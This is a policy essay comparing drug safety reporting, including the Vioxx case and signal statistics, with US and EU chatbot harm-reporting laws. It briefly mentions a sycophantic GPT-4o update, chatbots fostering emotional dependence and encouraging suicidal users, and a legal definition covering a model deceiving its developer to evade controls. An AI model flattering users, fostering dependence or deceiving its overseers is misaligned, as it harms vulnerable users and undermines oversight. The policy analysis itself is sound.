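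The rule gives patients and companies some protection. Reports identify patients by a code instead of by name, and a company that files a report may still deny that its drug caused the harm.

### The standing duty to monitor

Drug companies cannot avoid these duties by failing to look for evidence of harm. The US rule requires them to review information from any source, including unpublished papers, and to have written procedures for doing so. In Europe they must continuously monitor the safety of their drugs, which includes checking EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects.

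Under the ICH guideline, the 15 days normally start when anyone who works for the company, including a contractor, has the four elements. But companies should regularly screen the websites and apps they control, and there the 15 days start when somebody posts enough information for a valid report, even if no employee has seen it. Companies don't have to search other people's sites.

The guideline was written for patients who mention a side effect on a drug's website, not for people confiding in a chatbot. Still, it provides a practical way to handle the question of whether a company knows what its software has recorded, because the deadline does not depend on anyone's knowledge. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI could choose not to search its conversations for distress, a choice that a drug company would not have had with comparable information about side effects on its own website.

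### From a signal to a warning

Companies and regulators search individual reports, studies and medical journals for safety signals. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), a signal can point to a new link between a drug and an event or to a change in a known link, such as a side effect becoming more frequent.

In the EU, whoever detects a signal first validates it by checking that the evidence justifies further analysis. A regulator then has 30 days to decide whether to send the signal to the EU's expert committee on drug risks. If the committee wants a full assessment, the company usually gets two months to supply more data, and the committee takes another two to assess it. The committee can then recommend a new study, a changed label or a letter to doctors, or start a procedure that may take the drug off the market.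 It can also decide that nothing needs to change, and it publishes its recommendations either way.

People could die during a five-month assessment, so companies must tell regulators about an urgent problem within three working days of recognizing that it is urgent. Regulators can act before the assessment is finished.

Under the US labeling rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a drug company must add a warning about a significant hazard as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association", even if the cause has not been definitely established. That wording dates from 2006. The version in force when Vioxx was on sale was, if anything, stricter on companies, because reasonable evidence of an *association* with a serious hazard was enough to require a warning.

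A company can also strengthen a warning before the FDA has approved the new text. The FDA (2008) limited this to cases where the company has newly acquired information and sufficient evidence of a causal association. The consumer group Public Citizen had objected in its *Letter on the Ability of Drug Companies to Add Safety Warnings* that companies would use the causal standard to delay warnings. It also saw no reason to use the same test for when a company *may* warn and when it *must*. That seems right, although a premature warning can do harm if it frightens patients off a drug they need. Chatbot companies don't need permission to warn their users, so they have less excuse for waiting.

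### The proportional reporting ratio

Large databases hold far too many reports for people to read them all, so regulators use statistics to decide where to look. A common one is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, which the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006) sets out. It compares how large a share of one drug's reports name a particular harm with the share for all other drugs:

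PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports about the drug that name the harm, and *b* is the number of its other reports. *c* and *d* are the same counts for every other drug in the database. With invented numbers:

| | Reports naming the harm | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 98,800 | 99,000 |

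The harm appears in 30 of the drug's 1,000 reports (3%) and in about 0.2% of reports on other drugs, so the PRR is about 15. At the rate for other drugs, about two of the 1,000 reports would mention the harm.

Chance can produce a high ratio when there are few reports, so the agency also calculates a 95% confidence interval. The standard error of the logarithm of the PRR is

s = √(1/a + 1/c − 1/(a+b) − 1/(c+d))

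which is about 0.19 here. Dividing and multiplying the PRR by e^(1.96s) gives a range of about 10 to 22. With only three reports out of 100, the PRR would still be 15, but the range would be about 5 to 46. Under the 2006 thresholds, a drug and a harm deserve a closer look if there are at least three reports and the bottom of the range is 1 or more. Both versions of the example pass easily.

Choosing a threshold involves the same trade-off between precision and recall as it does for a crisis classifier. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) also judges a system by how soon it flags a problem, which matters just as much for a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

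### What the ratio cannot show

The database records reports of harm but not how many people took the drug, so a PRR of 15 does not mean that the drug makes the harm 15 times as likely. Thirty cases would be one in 100 if 3,000 people took the drug, but one in 100,000 if 3 million did. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a veterinary commentary, compares reports about two human painkillers. In 2024 there were 727 about paracetamol and 10 about meloxicam, probably because many more people take paracetamol.

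The PRR avoids the need for the missing number by comparing shares of reports, but this means a drug's PRR can rise because the drug causes fewer other problems. If the drug in the example caused so few other problems that it had only 300 reports in total, 30 of them naming the harm, its PRR would rise to about 50, although the drug would be safer overall.

Publicity distorts the ratio as well. If a news story led doctors to report 30 cases they would otherwise have ignored, the PRR would jump to 29 without any change in the drug. People who take a drug may also already be prone to the harm because of the illness it treats. Using such ratios to infer cause, or to calculate how common a harm is, can lead to unjustified alarm, according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*.

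Most harms never reach the database. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, in which the median rate of under-reporting was 94%. At that rate, 30 reports would represent 500 cases. But the middle half of the studies' estimates ran from 82% to 98%, according to a summary of the review in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. The 30 reports could therefore easily represent anywhere from about 170 to 1,500 cases.

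Underreporting distorts the PRR because doctors miss some kinds of harm more often than others. They are most likely to report something strange that starts soon after the first dose, but may not report even that. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* reports that Canada had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, and that only 4% reached the national reporting program. A heart attack in a 65-year-old with arthritis does not look strange, so a doctor is less likely to report it as a possible drug reaction.

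### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

Vioxx (rofecoxib) went on sale in the US in 1999. Merck had designed it to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers such as naproxen, which can cause ulcers and bleeding. Merck's VIGOR trial tested this in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, giving half of them Vioxx and half naproxen. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that Vioxx relieved the arthritis about as well as naproxen and caused roughly half as many serious stomach and bowel problems.

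Vioxx did much worse than naproxen on heart attacks. The article published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 included 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 4 in the naproxen group. Three more patients in the Vioxx group had heart attacks after the cutoff date for counting heart problems, which brought the totals to 20 and 4. In 2005, the journal's editors complained that at least two of the authors had known about these three cases well before publication. The authors replied that they had set the cutoff in advance. Merck had given the additional cases to the FDA, so the regulator had a fuller count than the doctors who read the article.

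Merck argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, much as aspirin does by making blood less likely to clot, and that Vioxx had not caused them. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show which drug was responsible for the difference. Merck's explanation was plausible, especially because participants could not take low-dose aspirin, which might have protected both groups.

If naproxen's protective effect alone explained why there were 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, naproxen must have prevented 80% of them, whereas aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. Four is a small number, so the broader count of heart attacks, strokes and similar events is a better guide. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* gives the risk of these events on Vioxx as 2.37 times the risk on naproxen, with a range of 1.39 to 4.06. At the bottom of that range,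 naproxen would have prevented 28% of the events, which is about what aspirin can do. Merck's explanation was therefore possible, but only if the true figure was at the low end of the range.

There was also reason to suspect Vioxx itself, because drugs of its type reduce the body's production of prostacyclin, a substance that helps prevent clots. *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system* describes how this reduction raised concerns about the heart before there were any clinical data.

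Merck did have other evidence in its favor. In 2001, its researchers pooled the company's earlier trials and found no higher rate of heart problems with Vioxx than with placebo. But most of those trials were short, and many used lower doses than VIGOR.

### Two years to change a label

Merck announced the VIGOR results in March 2000, and the FDA's advisers discussed them in February 2001. That September the FDA sent Merck a warning letter accusing it of playing down the heart findings in its marketing. The label changed in April 2002, 25 months after the announcement. The new label gave the heart attack figures and advised caution in patients with a history of heart disease, but it put this under "Precautions", a weaker heading than "Warnings", and described the significance of the findings as unknown.

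A fivefold difference in a randomized trial, with a known mechanism behind it, seems like reasonable evidence of an association in 2000. Even if the difference came from naproxen's benefit rather than harm from Vioxx, as Merck could argue, a doctor choosing between the two drugs would have wanted to know about it, since a patient with a weak heart was apparently better off on naproxen in either case.

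The FDA shares the blame for the delay. It had to negotiate the wording of the label with Merck because it lacked the power to order a change, which Congress gave it in 2007. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 2002 analysis in which outside researchers used previously unpublished data from FDA reports and found a significant increase in serious clotting problems on Vioxx.

### APPROVe, the withdrawal and the settlement

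The answer came from APPROVe, a trial in which Merck tested whether Vioxx could prevent polyps, growths in the colon that sometimes turn into cancer. It compared Vioxx with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain any difference between the groups. Of the 2,586 participants, 46 on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other events caused by clots, according to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. The rates were 1.5 events per 100 people treated for a year on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on September 30, 2004, within about a week of learning the results.

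The difference of 0.72 explains why doctors' reports had not exposed the danger. A doctor with 30 patients on Vioxx would have seen one extra event about every four and a half years, among patients who were often old enough to be at risk of heart attacks anyway. Yet a million people taking the drug for a year would have had about 7,200 extra events. *Natural anti-inflammatory agents for pain relief* estimates that 15 to 20 million Americans were taking Vioxx or similar drugs long term within a few years of their launch.

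Merck argues that it acted responsibly because it disclosed the VIGOR results promptly, had placebo trials that seemed reassuring, kept studying the drug and withdrew it without an FDA order. Much of this is true. The duties to collect and report information mostly worked, and Merck acted fast once the evidence was clear.

The duty to investigate worked less well. Merck never completed a trial designed mainly to measure Vioxx's effects on the heart. Such a trial, with 10,000 participants, could have started in 2000 and recorded as many events as APPROVe in under a year. Merck's one good reply is that a quick trial might have missed the risk, which in APPROVe seemed to appear only after 18 months. But in 2006 the journal that had published APPROVe withdrew the 18-month claim after Merck found an error in the statistics.

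In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 lawsuits. It admitted no fault and had won most of the cases that had gone to trial, often because it is hard to show that a drug caused a particular person's heart attack. Four years later it agreed to pay the US government and states another $950 million and to plead guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The civil settlement also covered allegations that Merck had made misleading statements about the drug's safety for the heart.

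After its 2025 study with MIT linked heavy use of ChatGPT to dependence, OpenAI was in a position a little like Merck's. Like Merck, it had an innocent explanation that might well have been right. The evidence was far weaker than VIGOR's and the harm much milder than a heart attack, but in both cases the company was best placed to run the experiment that could show whether its product was causing the harm.

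### A denominator without outcomes

Drug databases don't record how many people take a drug, but a chatbot company knows how many people use its product, for how many hours and in which version. It can therefore calculate directly what share of users show signs of distress at each level of use, the equivalent of a drug dose, without needing a PRR.

A chatbot company lacks records of what later happened to its users. Doctors' reports on drugs are few and uneven, but each one describes something that happened to a patient, such as a death or a hospital stay. To learn as much about its users, the company would need reports from families and doctors, or a study that links consenting users' accounts to their medical records.

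### What would count as a case?

Drug regulators use a shared dictionary of medical terms and, for some reactions, internationally agreed case definitions. No comparable standard exists for emotional dependence on a chatbot. OpenAI wrote its own definition of "emotional reliance", and a competitor could count the same conversation differently. A company could also improve its figures by narrowing the definition. This is the easiest of the problems to fix, because committees of doctors have written case definitions for things that are harder to define.

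The volume of reports is a more difficult problem. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 1.2 million users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. If one in ten of those cases counted as serious under the drug rules, OpenAI would have to file about six million reports a year. The FDA receives roughly two million a year for all drugs combined. Regulators could keep the number manageable by requiring individual reports only for deaths, suicide attempts and hospital stays, and asking for everything else as rates.

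Changes in those rates would probably be more useful than any single report, because with so many users, some will be suicidal whatever the chatbot does. For chatbots, the best part of the FDA's system to copy might be a rule it dropped in 1997, which required companies to report quickly when a known reaction to a drug became more frequent.

The word "unexpected" would also need a new definition, because it currently depends on a drug's label and chatbots don't have labels. If regulators let AI companies write their own, a company could list every conceivable harm in its terms of use and then have nothing unexpected to report. Drug companies can't easily do this because the FDA reviews their labels.

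### No prescriber, and a product that keeps changing

Most strong drugs reach patients through a doctor, who decides whether the drug suits them, sets the dose and may notice when something goes wrong. US courts generally let a drug company meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor. A chatbot company has no such intermediary, so it would have to warn users directly, some of whom may be unable to take in a warning, and rely on relatives to report harm. Relatives seem willing to do this, judging by the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied.

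Vioxx's molecule did not change between 1999 and 2004, so evidence about it could build up over five years. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, so a report due within 15 days about a user harmed on the first day could have arrived after that version was gone. Reports on chatbots would need shorter deadlines and would need to identify the exact version and settings, much as drug reports include a lot number.

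The great advantage of frequent changes is that each new version can be an experiment. Suppose a company gives a new version to a million randomly chosen users and keeps another million on the old one. If 0.15% of the second group show signs of suicidal planning in a week, that is 1,500 people. A version that raised the rate by a tenth would produce 1,650, a gap of 2.7 standard errors if the classifier that flags these signs made no mistakes. False flags would make the difference harder to detect, and a higher rate might only mean that users confide more in the new version. Even so, a chatbot company could have a first indication within a week, whereas Merck needed years to learn what Vioxx did to the heart.

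Discontinuing a product can also hurt people. The drug rules count harm from withdrawal as an adverse event, so under similar rules OpenAI would have had to track what happened to people who depended on GPT-4o after it retired the model in February 2026.

### When the distress comes first

Some people are already suicidal when they turn to a chatbot, just as people who take antidepressants are already depressed. Drug regulators have dealt with this problem before.

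In 2004 the FDA examined whether antidepressants were making some young people suicidal. Reports from doctors could not answer this, so the agency pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials with more than 4,400 children and teenagers. About 4% of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% of those on placebo. Both groups were already ill, so their illness could not explain the difference. None of the participants died by suicide, but the FDA still required a boxed warning, its strongest kind. It left the drugs on the market because they also help people.

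## Laws that make chatbot companies report harm

Suppose a chatbot company reads a sample of conversations every week and finds that signs of emotional dependence have risen from 0.15% of users to 0.30% since its last update, but it knows of no injury. A drug company with a comparable finding would have to assess it as a possible safety signal. The chatbot company probably would not have to report the finding to any government under the main American and European laws adopted by December 2026, although one California law might require it to write the finding down.

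Laws that make chatbot companies report harm are new. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes 2025 as the first year in which several US states introduced or passed bills aimed at chatbots. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary.

### Counting referrals to crisis lines

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give humanlike responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". That probably includes ChatGPT, though not a bot that only handles customer service. An operator must have a protocol to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis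 service, and must publish details of the protocol.

From July 1, 2027, operators must also report once a year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports online. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals the chatbot issued in the previous calendar year and describe the company's protocols on suicidal thoughts. The reports do not cover dependence, so the doubling would not appear in them.

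The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have a million users, 1,500 of them in crisis. One uses a sensitive classifier and issues 10,000 referrals, while the other uses a strict one and issues 700. The second company looks safer, but it has missed at least 800 people in crisis. Readers could interpret the numbers better if they knew how many users each company had and how often its classifier was wrong. But the law allows the reports to include only the listed items, so companies would have to publish those figures elsewhere.

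An earlier version of the bill would have required more useful numbers. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, companies would have counted how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up the subject. The second count would have provided information about the product, not just its users. The bill would also have required outside audits and, according to another analysis, which mentions users who develop "intense emotional dependency on bots", banned reward systems that foster addictive use. None of these provisions survived. The final law still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which is odd because the report no longer has to include such a measurement.

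Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A user who became dependent would have to show that the company broke one of the law's rules, for instance by having no crisis protocol, and none of those rules prohibits fostering dependence in adults.

New York's companion law, in force since November 5, 2025, requires no reports. The New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) lists the law's five sections, and none concerns reporting to the state. Companies must make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and must refer users to crisis services, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. They must also tell users that they are talking to an AI. The maximum penalty is $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.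 Without reports, the attorney general, who enforces the law, would have to learn of a failure from a complaint, the press or an investigation.

### Adam's Law

California went much further on September 10, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the law limits children by default to one hour of continuous chatbot use and two hours a day. Most of the law's duties begin on July 1, 2027, and protect users under 18. A company that does not determine its users' ages must give nearly all these protections to everyone.

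The dependence finding could matter under this law, whose final text (CalMatters, 2026) covers "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risk of such harm and take reasonable steps to reduce any risk it identifies. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support, flattering them excessively or claiming to have emotions.

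If the doubling appeared among children, the company would have to ask whether its update had broken those rules. It would also struggle to justify leaving the finding out of its next risk assessment, which must summarize the results of "any evaluation of each covered harm". It could argue that signs of dependence are not severe harm, which would be true for many children.

But the risk assessment stays in the company's files. An outside auditor checks whether the company is following the law, but the first audit for chatbots already on the market is not due until January 1, 2029. The company then has 30 business days to send the attorney general a summary and 90 days to post a shorter one online. If the doubling happened in the fall of 2027, the public might first read about it in the spring of 2029. They might not learn of it even then, because the summaries describe the company's policies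 and controls and do not have to include any figures on how children are doing.

*A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release from the bill's authors, describes audits "with findings submitted to the California Attorney General." This description is generous, because the attorney general receives only the company's summary of the findings. The attorney general can get the full report only by requesting it with cause, and must then keep it confidential.

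A June 2026 draft of the law would have covered the finding more directly. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that draft, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the risk assessment had to consider "empirical data from actual use", which would include the weekly sample. The final law drops that phrase and refers instead to benchmarks, research and the company's methods of evaluation.

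If a company knows from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously harmed themselves, Adam's Law requires it to notify a parent, if practicable, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. A more surprising gap is that the company does not have to tell the state. In another case like the Raines', the law would preserve evidence for the family's lawsuit, but the company might not tell any regulator about the death.

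The penalties depend on what a company knew. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over violations of several of the law's protections, including the rule on emotional reliance, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

### Laws written for catastrophes

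California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is closer to drug safety reporting because it requires companies to report incidents by a deadline. It applies to companies that train the most powerful AI models, so a small companion app built on another company's model is exempt. Companies covered by the law must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

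The definition leaves out nearly all the harm described in the chatbot lawsuits. As AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets it out, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

1. theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that causes death or injury
2. harm from a "catastrophic risk"
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
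4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evaded control. Suicides after months of conversation with a chatbot would not meet this definition, even if there were a hundred, because each would be a separate incident.

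A lawyer might argue under the third item, which requires only one injury, that a developer has lost control of a model if it keeps encouraging a suicidal user despite being trained not to. The law does not define loss of control, but its opening findings list it alongside hacking and biological attacks as a source of catastrophe, so a court would probably reject the argument. The doubling would not qualify anyway, because the company knows of no injury.

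New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Amendments signed in March brought it into line with California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a stricter deadline of 72 hours after a company determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, so a company cannot delay the report just by putting off a conclusion. This would be a good rule for reports about users in distress too, but the Act does not apply it to them.

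Illinois has followed, requiring companies to report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard. If so, the standard has little to do with how chatbots affect their users. Illinois's whistleblower protections may not cover an analyst who measures emotional dependence, because the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly defines a covered employee as one who works on the risk of critical safety incidents.

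Legislators could widen these laws without rewriting them. Another Illinois bill, SB 3261, defines "child safety incident" to include death or bodily injury to a minor (Illinois General Assembly). A reporting rule using that definition could apply to a single child's death, but it still wouldn't cover dependence that causes no injury.

### The European Union's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident much more broadly. The definition includes any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health.

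The Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying many of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so the delay would have little effect on what chatbot companies must report.

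The other, more important rule has applied since August 2025. It requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", though the reports are not public. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 10 days for reporting a death and 15 days for serious harm to health, including mental health. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

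Under the code, a company could have to report one adult's suicide or psychotic breakdown if it had good reason to think its model had contributed. The doubling in signs of dependence would not qualify on its own, because it is not serious harm to anyone's health. If the company followed up with the users in its sample and learned that one of them had gone to hospital after weeks of conversation with the chatbot, it might have 15 days to report.

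Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess every year whether their services have serious negative effects on users' mental well-being, and to publish the assessment later. These duties apply to a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it, or a search service within it, as very large.

### Who would have to report the doubling

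| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What the public sees | Does dependence count as harm? | Must the company report the doubling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Companion chatbot operators, to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly from July 2027 | Data posted online | No | No |
| New York companion law | Nobody | None | Nothing | No | No |
| Adam's Law (California) | Larger operators with child users, to the attorney general | 30 business days after an audit; first audits due by 2029 | A high-level summary | Only if severe, and in children | No, but it may belong in the next risk assessment |
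| SB 53 (California) | Makers of the most powerful models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | No | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Makers of the most powerful models, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency | Anonymized yearly summary from 2028 | No | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Makers of the most powerful models, to the AI Office | 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm to health | Nothing | Only if it seriously harms someone's health | No |

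Reporting duties under American law barely change if someone is hurt. If an adult user attempted suicide and the company knew why, only the EU rules would be likely to require a prompt report to a government. If the user were a child in California, the company would have to tell a parent.

### What regulators have asked for directly

Regulators can also order companies to provide information. On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It used its 6(b) power, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The questions covered how the companies make money from engagement and how they measure, test and monitor harm before and after release, with a focus on children.

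A company with a weekly sample like the one in the example would have struggled to answer the last of those questions honestly without mentioning the sample. The orders therefore covered the kind of information that the statutes leave out, but only once, and the answers went to the agency, not the public. The FTC appears not to have published a report on them by early December 2026. Its study of social media and video streaming began with similar orders in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024. At that pace, a chatbot report would appear in mid-2029.

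Australia's online safety regulator used a similar power in October 2025, when it sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies, including Character Technologies, asking how they protect children.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards to "mitigate the harm caused by sycophantic and delusional outputs" (quoted in Moore and colleagues). They called such outputs "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate people, and mentioned "emotional over-reliance" as a concern, in passages quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The attorneys general wanted companies to handle harmful outputs roughly as they handle data breaches, by publishing response times and notifying affected users directly. They also wanted outside auditors to be free to publish findings without the company's approval.

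A company could ignore the letter without paying a fine, because the letter is not a law. But its signatories enforce consumer protection law, which states have since used to sue OpenAI.

Notifying affected users directly is a good idea, but the company in the example would find it difficult. Suppose it has a billion users and samples 100,000 of them. It would find about 300 who show signs of dependence and could write to them, but about three million others would remain unidentified. To reach them, the company would have to run its classifier on everyone's conversations and then tell many people, some of them wrongly, that they seem too attached to a chatbot. It could instead show all users a notice in the product that the latest update may encourage dependence, which would reach everyone without singling anyone out.

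### Bills and rules elsewhere

Some of the 2026 bills would add more reporting. Utah's HB 438 would require chatbot operators to report every year to the Governor's Office of Economic Opportunity, which could investigate their compliance, according to the Utah Legislature. A New York bill would instead ban companion features that it defines as unsafe for minors, according to the New York State Senate. Such a ban could reduce dependence more than reporting would if legislators chose the right features, but they would need data from the companies to identify them.

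Outside the US, governments have concentrated on what chatbots may say to children and on illegal content. Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with one another, but in February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's illegal content rules to all AI chatbots. In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to keep children away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm. Canada's debate has mostly been about when companies should call the police. None of this would require a company to tell a regulator that more of its users were becoming dependent on its chatbot.

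### An adverse event scheme for chatbots

Adam's Law begins to set up a system for reporting harm. From July 2027, companies that allow child users must give third parties, such as parents and teachers, a way to report incidents involving risks to a child's safety. By January 1, 2028, the attorney general must open a similar channel for consumers' complaints about companion chatbots. A mother who notices that her son has stopped seeing his friends could report it through either channel.

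Unlike drug reporting rules, the law does not define a valid report, require the company to investigate one within a set time, or make it pass serious ones on to the state. The June draft would have let people who used a company's reporting channel read other people's reports. It also included a yearly public report from the attorney general and a way for researchers to study anonymized audit data, which would have provided some of the shared data that researchers want. None of these three provisions was in the bill that passed.

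The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from an industry coalition, called an early version of the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless legislators amended it. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the coalition thought the duties were too prescriptive and burdensome, and another group, American Innovators Network, warned of disproportionate costs for startups.

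The cost objection is weak for large companies. OpenAI already had the classifiers it needed to publish rates of distress in October 2025, and doing so again every quarter would cost it very little. The objection is much stronger for a startup with ten employees, so legislators exempted companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue from the audits until 2032. But the exemption is based on ability to pay rather than danger, and a small app that sells artificial girlfriends may well have a higher share of dependent users than ChatGPT does. The company behind such an app could calculate a few standard rates with free software and submit them, even if it could not afford an auditor.

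Privacy is a harder problem because investigators need the conversations that users want deleted. The June draft would have put children's chats into an "ephemeral mode" by default, deleting them within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. That would have protected children from leaks and from snooping by the company, but it could also have destroyed the record of a decline like Adam Raine's. The final law instead switches off the chatbot's memory by default and makes companies keep conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. This seems the better compromise. A regulator who only wants to know whether dependence is rising needs anonymous counts, not conversations, and SB 243 already bars personal information from the reports it requires.

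News coverage can also inflate the number of complaints, as it can with drug reports. The attorney general cannot calculate complaint rates without knowing how many people use each chatbot, and Adam's Law does not require companies to disclose that.

The noise in rates from a company's own classifiers is easier to manage, because a regulator can decide how large a sample to require. If the company in the example samples 10,000 users a week, the doubling is a rise from 15 people to 30, or 2.2 standard errors. A rule requiring a report for any rise above two standard errors would catch it, but would also produce about one false alarm a year for each sign the company tracked, because the rule would be applied 52 times a year. With 100,000 users, the rise is from 150 to 300, or about seven standard errors. The regulator could then set the threshold at four and almost never receive a false alarm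 caused by chance.

The company would still have to use the same classifier before and after the update, and the report would not show that the update was the cause. But within days of drawing the sample, the company could send the regulator two numbers, the date of the update, and a plan for finding out whether the update was the cause, without revealing anything about any individual user.

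## Whether a duty to act on findings discourages looking for them

A company that has to report any sharp rise in emotional dependence among its users can avoid doing so by cancelling the weekly sample that would reveal it. Most duties triggered by a finding have this weakness. Executives may prefer not to learn about a harm if knowing about it would oblige the company to warn its users, rebuild its product or pay higher damages.

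### When a company would rather not test

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, built an economic model of this worry. Each company sells a different product and does not know at first how much harm it causes. It can find out by paying for a test, which costs some companies more than others. Customers know how risky such products are in general, but not whether a particular company has tested its product or what it learned. Under mandatory disclosure, a company must publish whatever it learns, while under voluntary disclosure it can withhold it. The basic model assumes that companies are not liable for harm.

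Suppose a million people might subscribe to a hypothetical chatbot that costs nothing to run. The most they would pay for a harmless version is spread evenly between $0 and $100. The expected harm to each user is either $10 or $50, with equal odds. Customers subtract the harm they expect from what they will pay, so the company's profit depends on how much harm they expect.

| Harm customers expect | Best price | Subscribers | Profit |
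|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $45 | 450,000 | $20.25 million |
| $30 | $35 | 350,000 | $12.25 million |
| $40 | $30 | 300,000 | $9 million |
| $50 | $25 | 250,000 | $6.25 million |

Under mandatory disclosure, a company that tests earns $20.25 million or $6.25 million depending on the result, for an average of $13.25 million. If it does not test, customers assume the average harm of $30 and it earns $12.25 million. The test is therefore worth $1 million to the company, which will not run it if it costs $1.2 million. Polinsky and Shavell prove that with demand of this kind the information is worth twice as much to society as to the company, or $2 million here, so society loses when the company skips the test.

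Now suppose disclosure is voluntary, two-thirds of companies can test for $1.2 million, and testing would cost the rest more than it is worth. Companies with good results publish them and the others stay silent. Half of the silent companies have a bad result and half have never tested, so customers expect a harm of $40 from any silent company. A company that tests earns $20.25 million if the result is good and $9 million if it is bad, while a company that does not test earns $9 million. The test is now worth about $5.6 million, so companies that can run it for $1.2 million do so.

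Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing but lets companies hide bad results. Polinsky and Shavell's main finding is that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. In this example the two rules nearly tie, at about $18.4 million per company under mandatory disclosure and $18.3 million under voluntary disclosure, after subtracting the cost of testing.

### What liability changes

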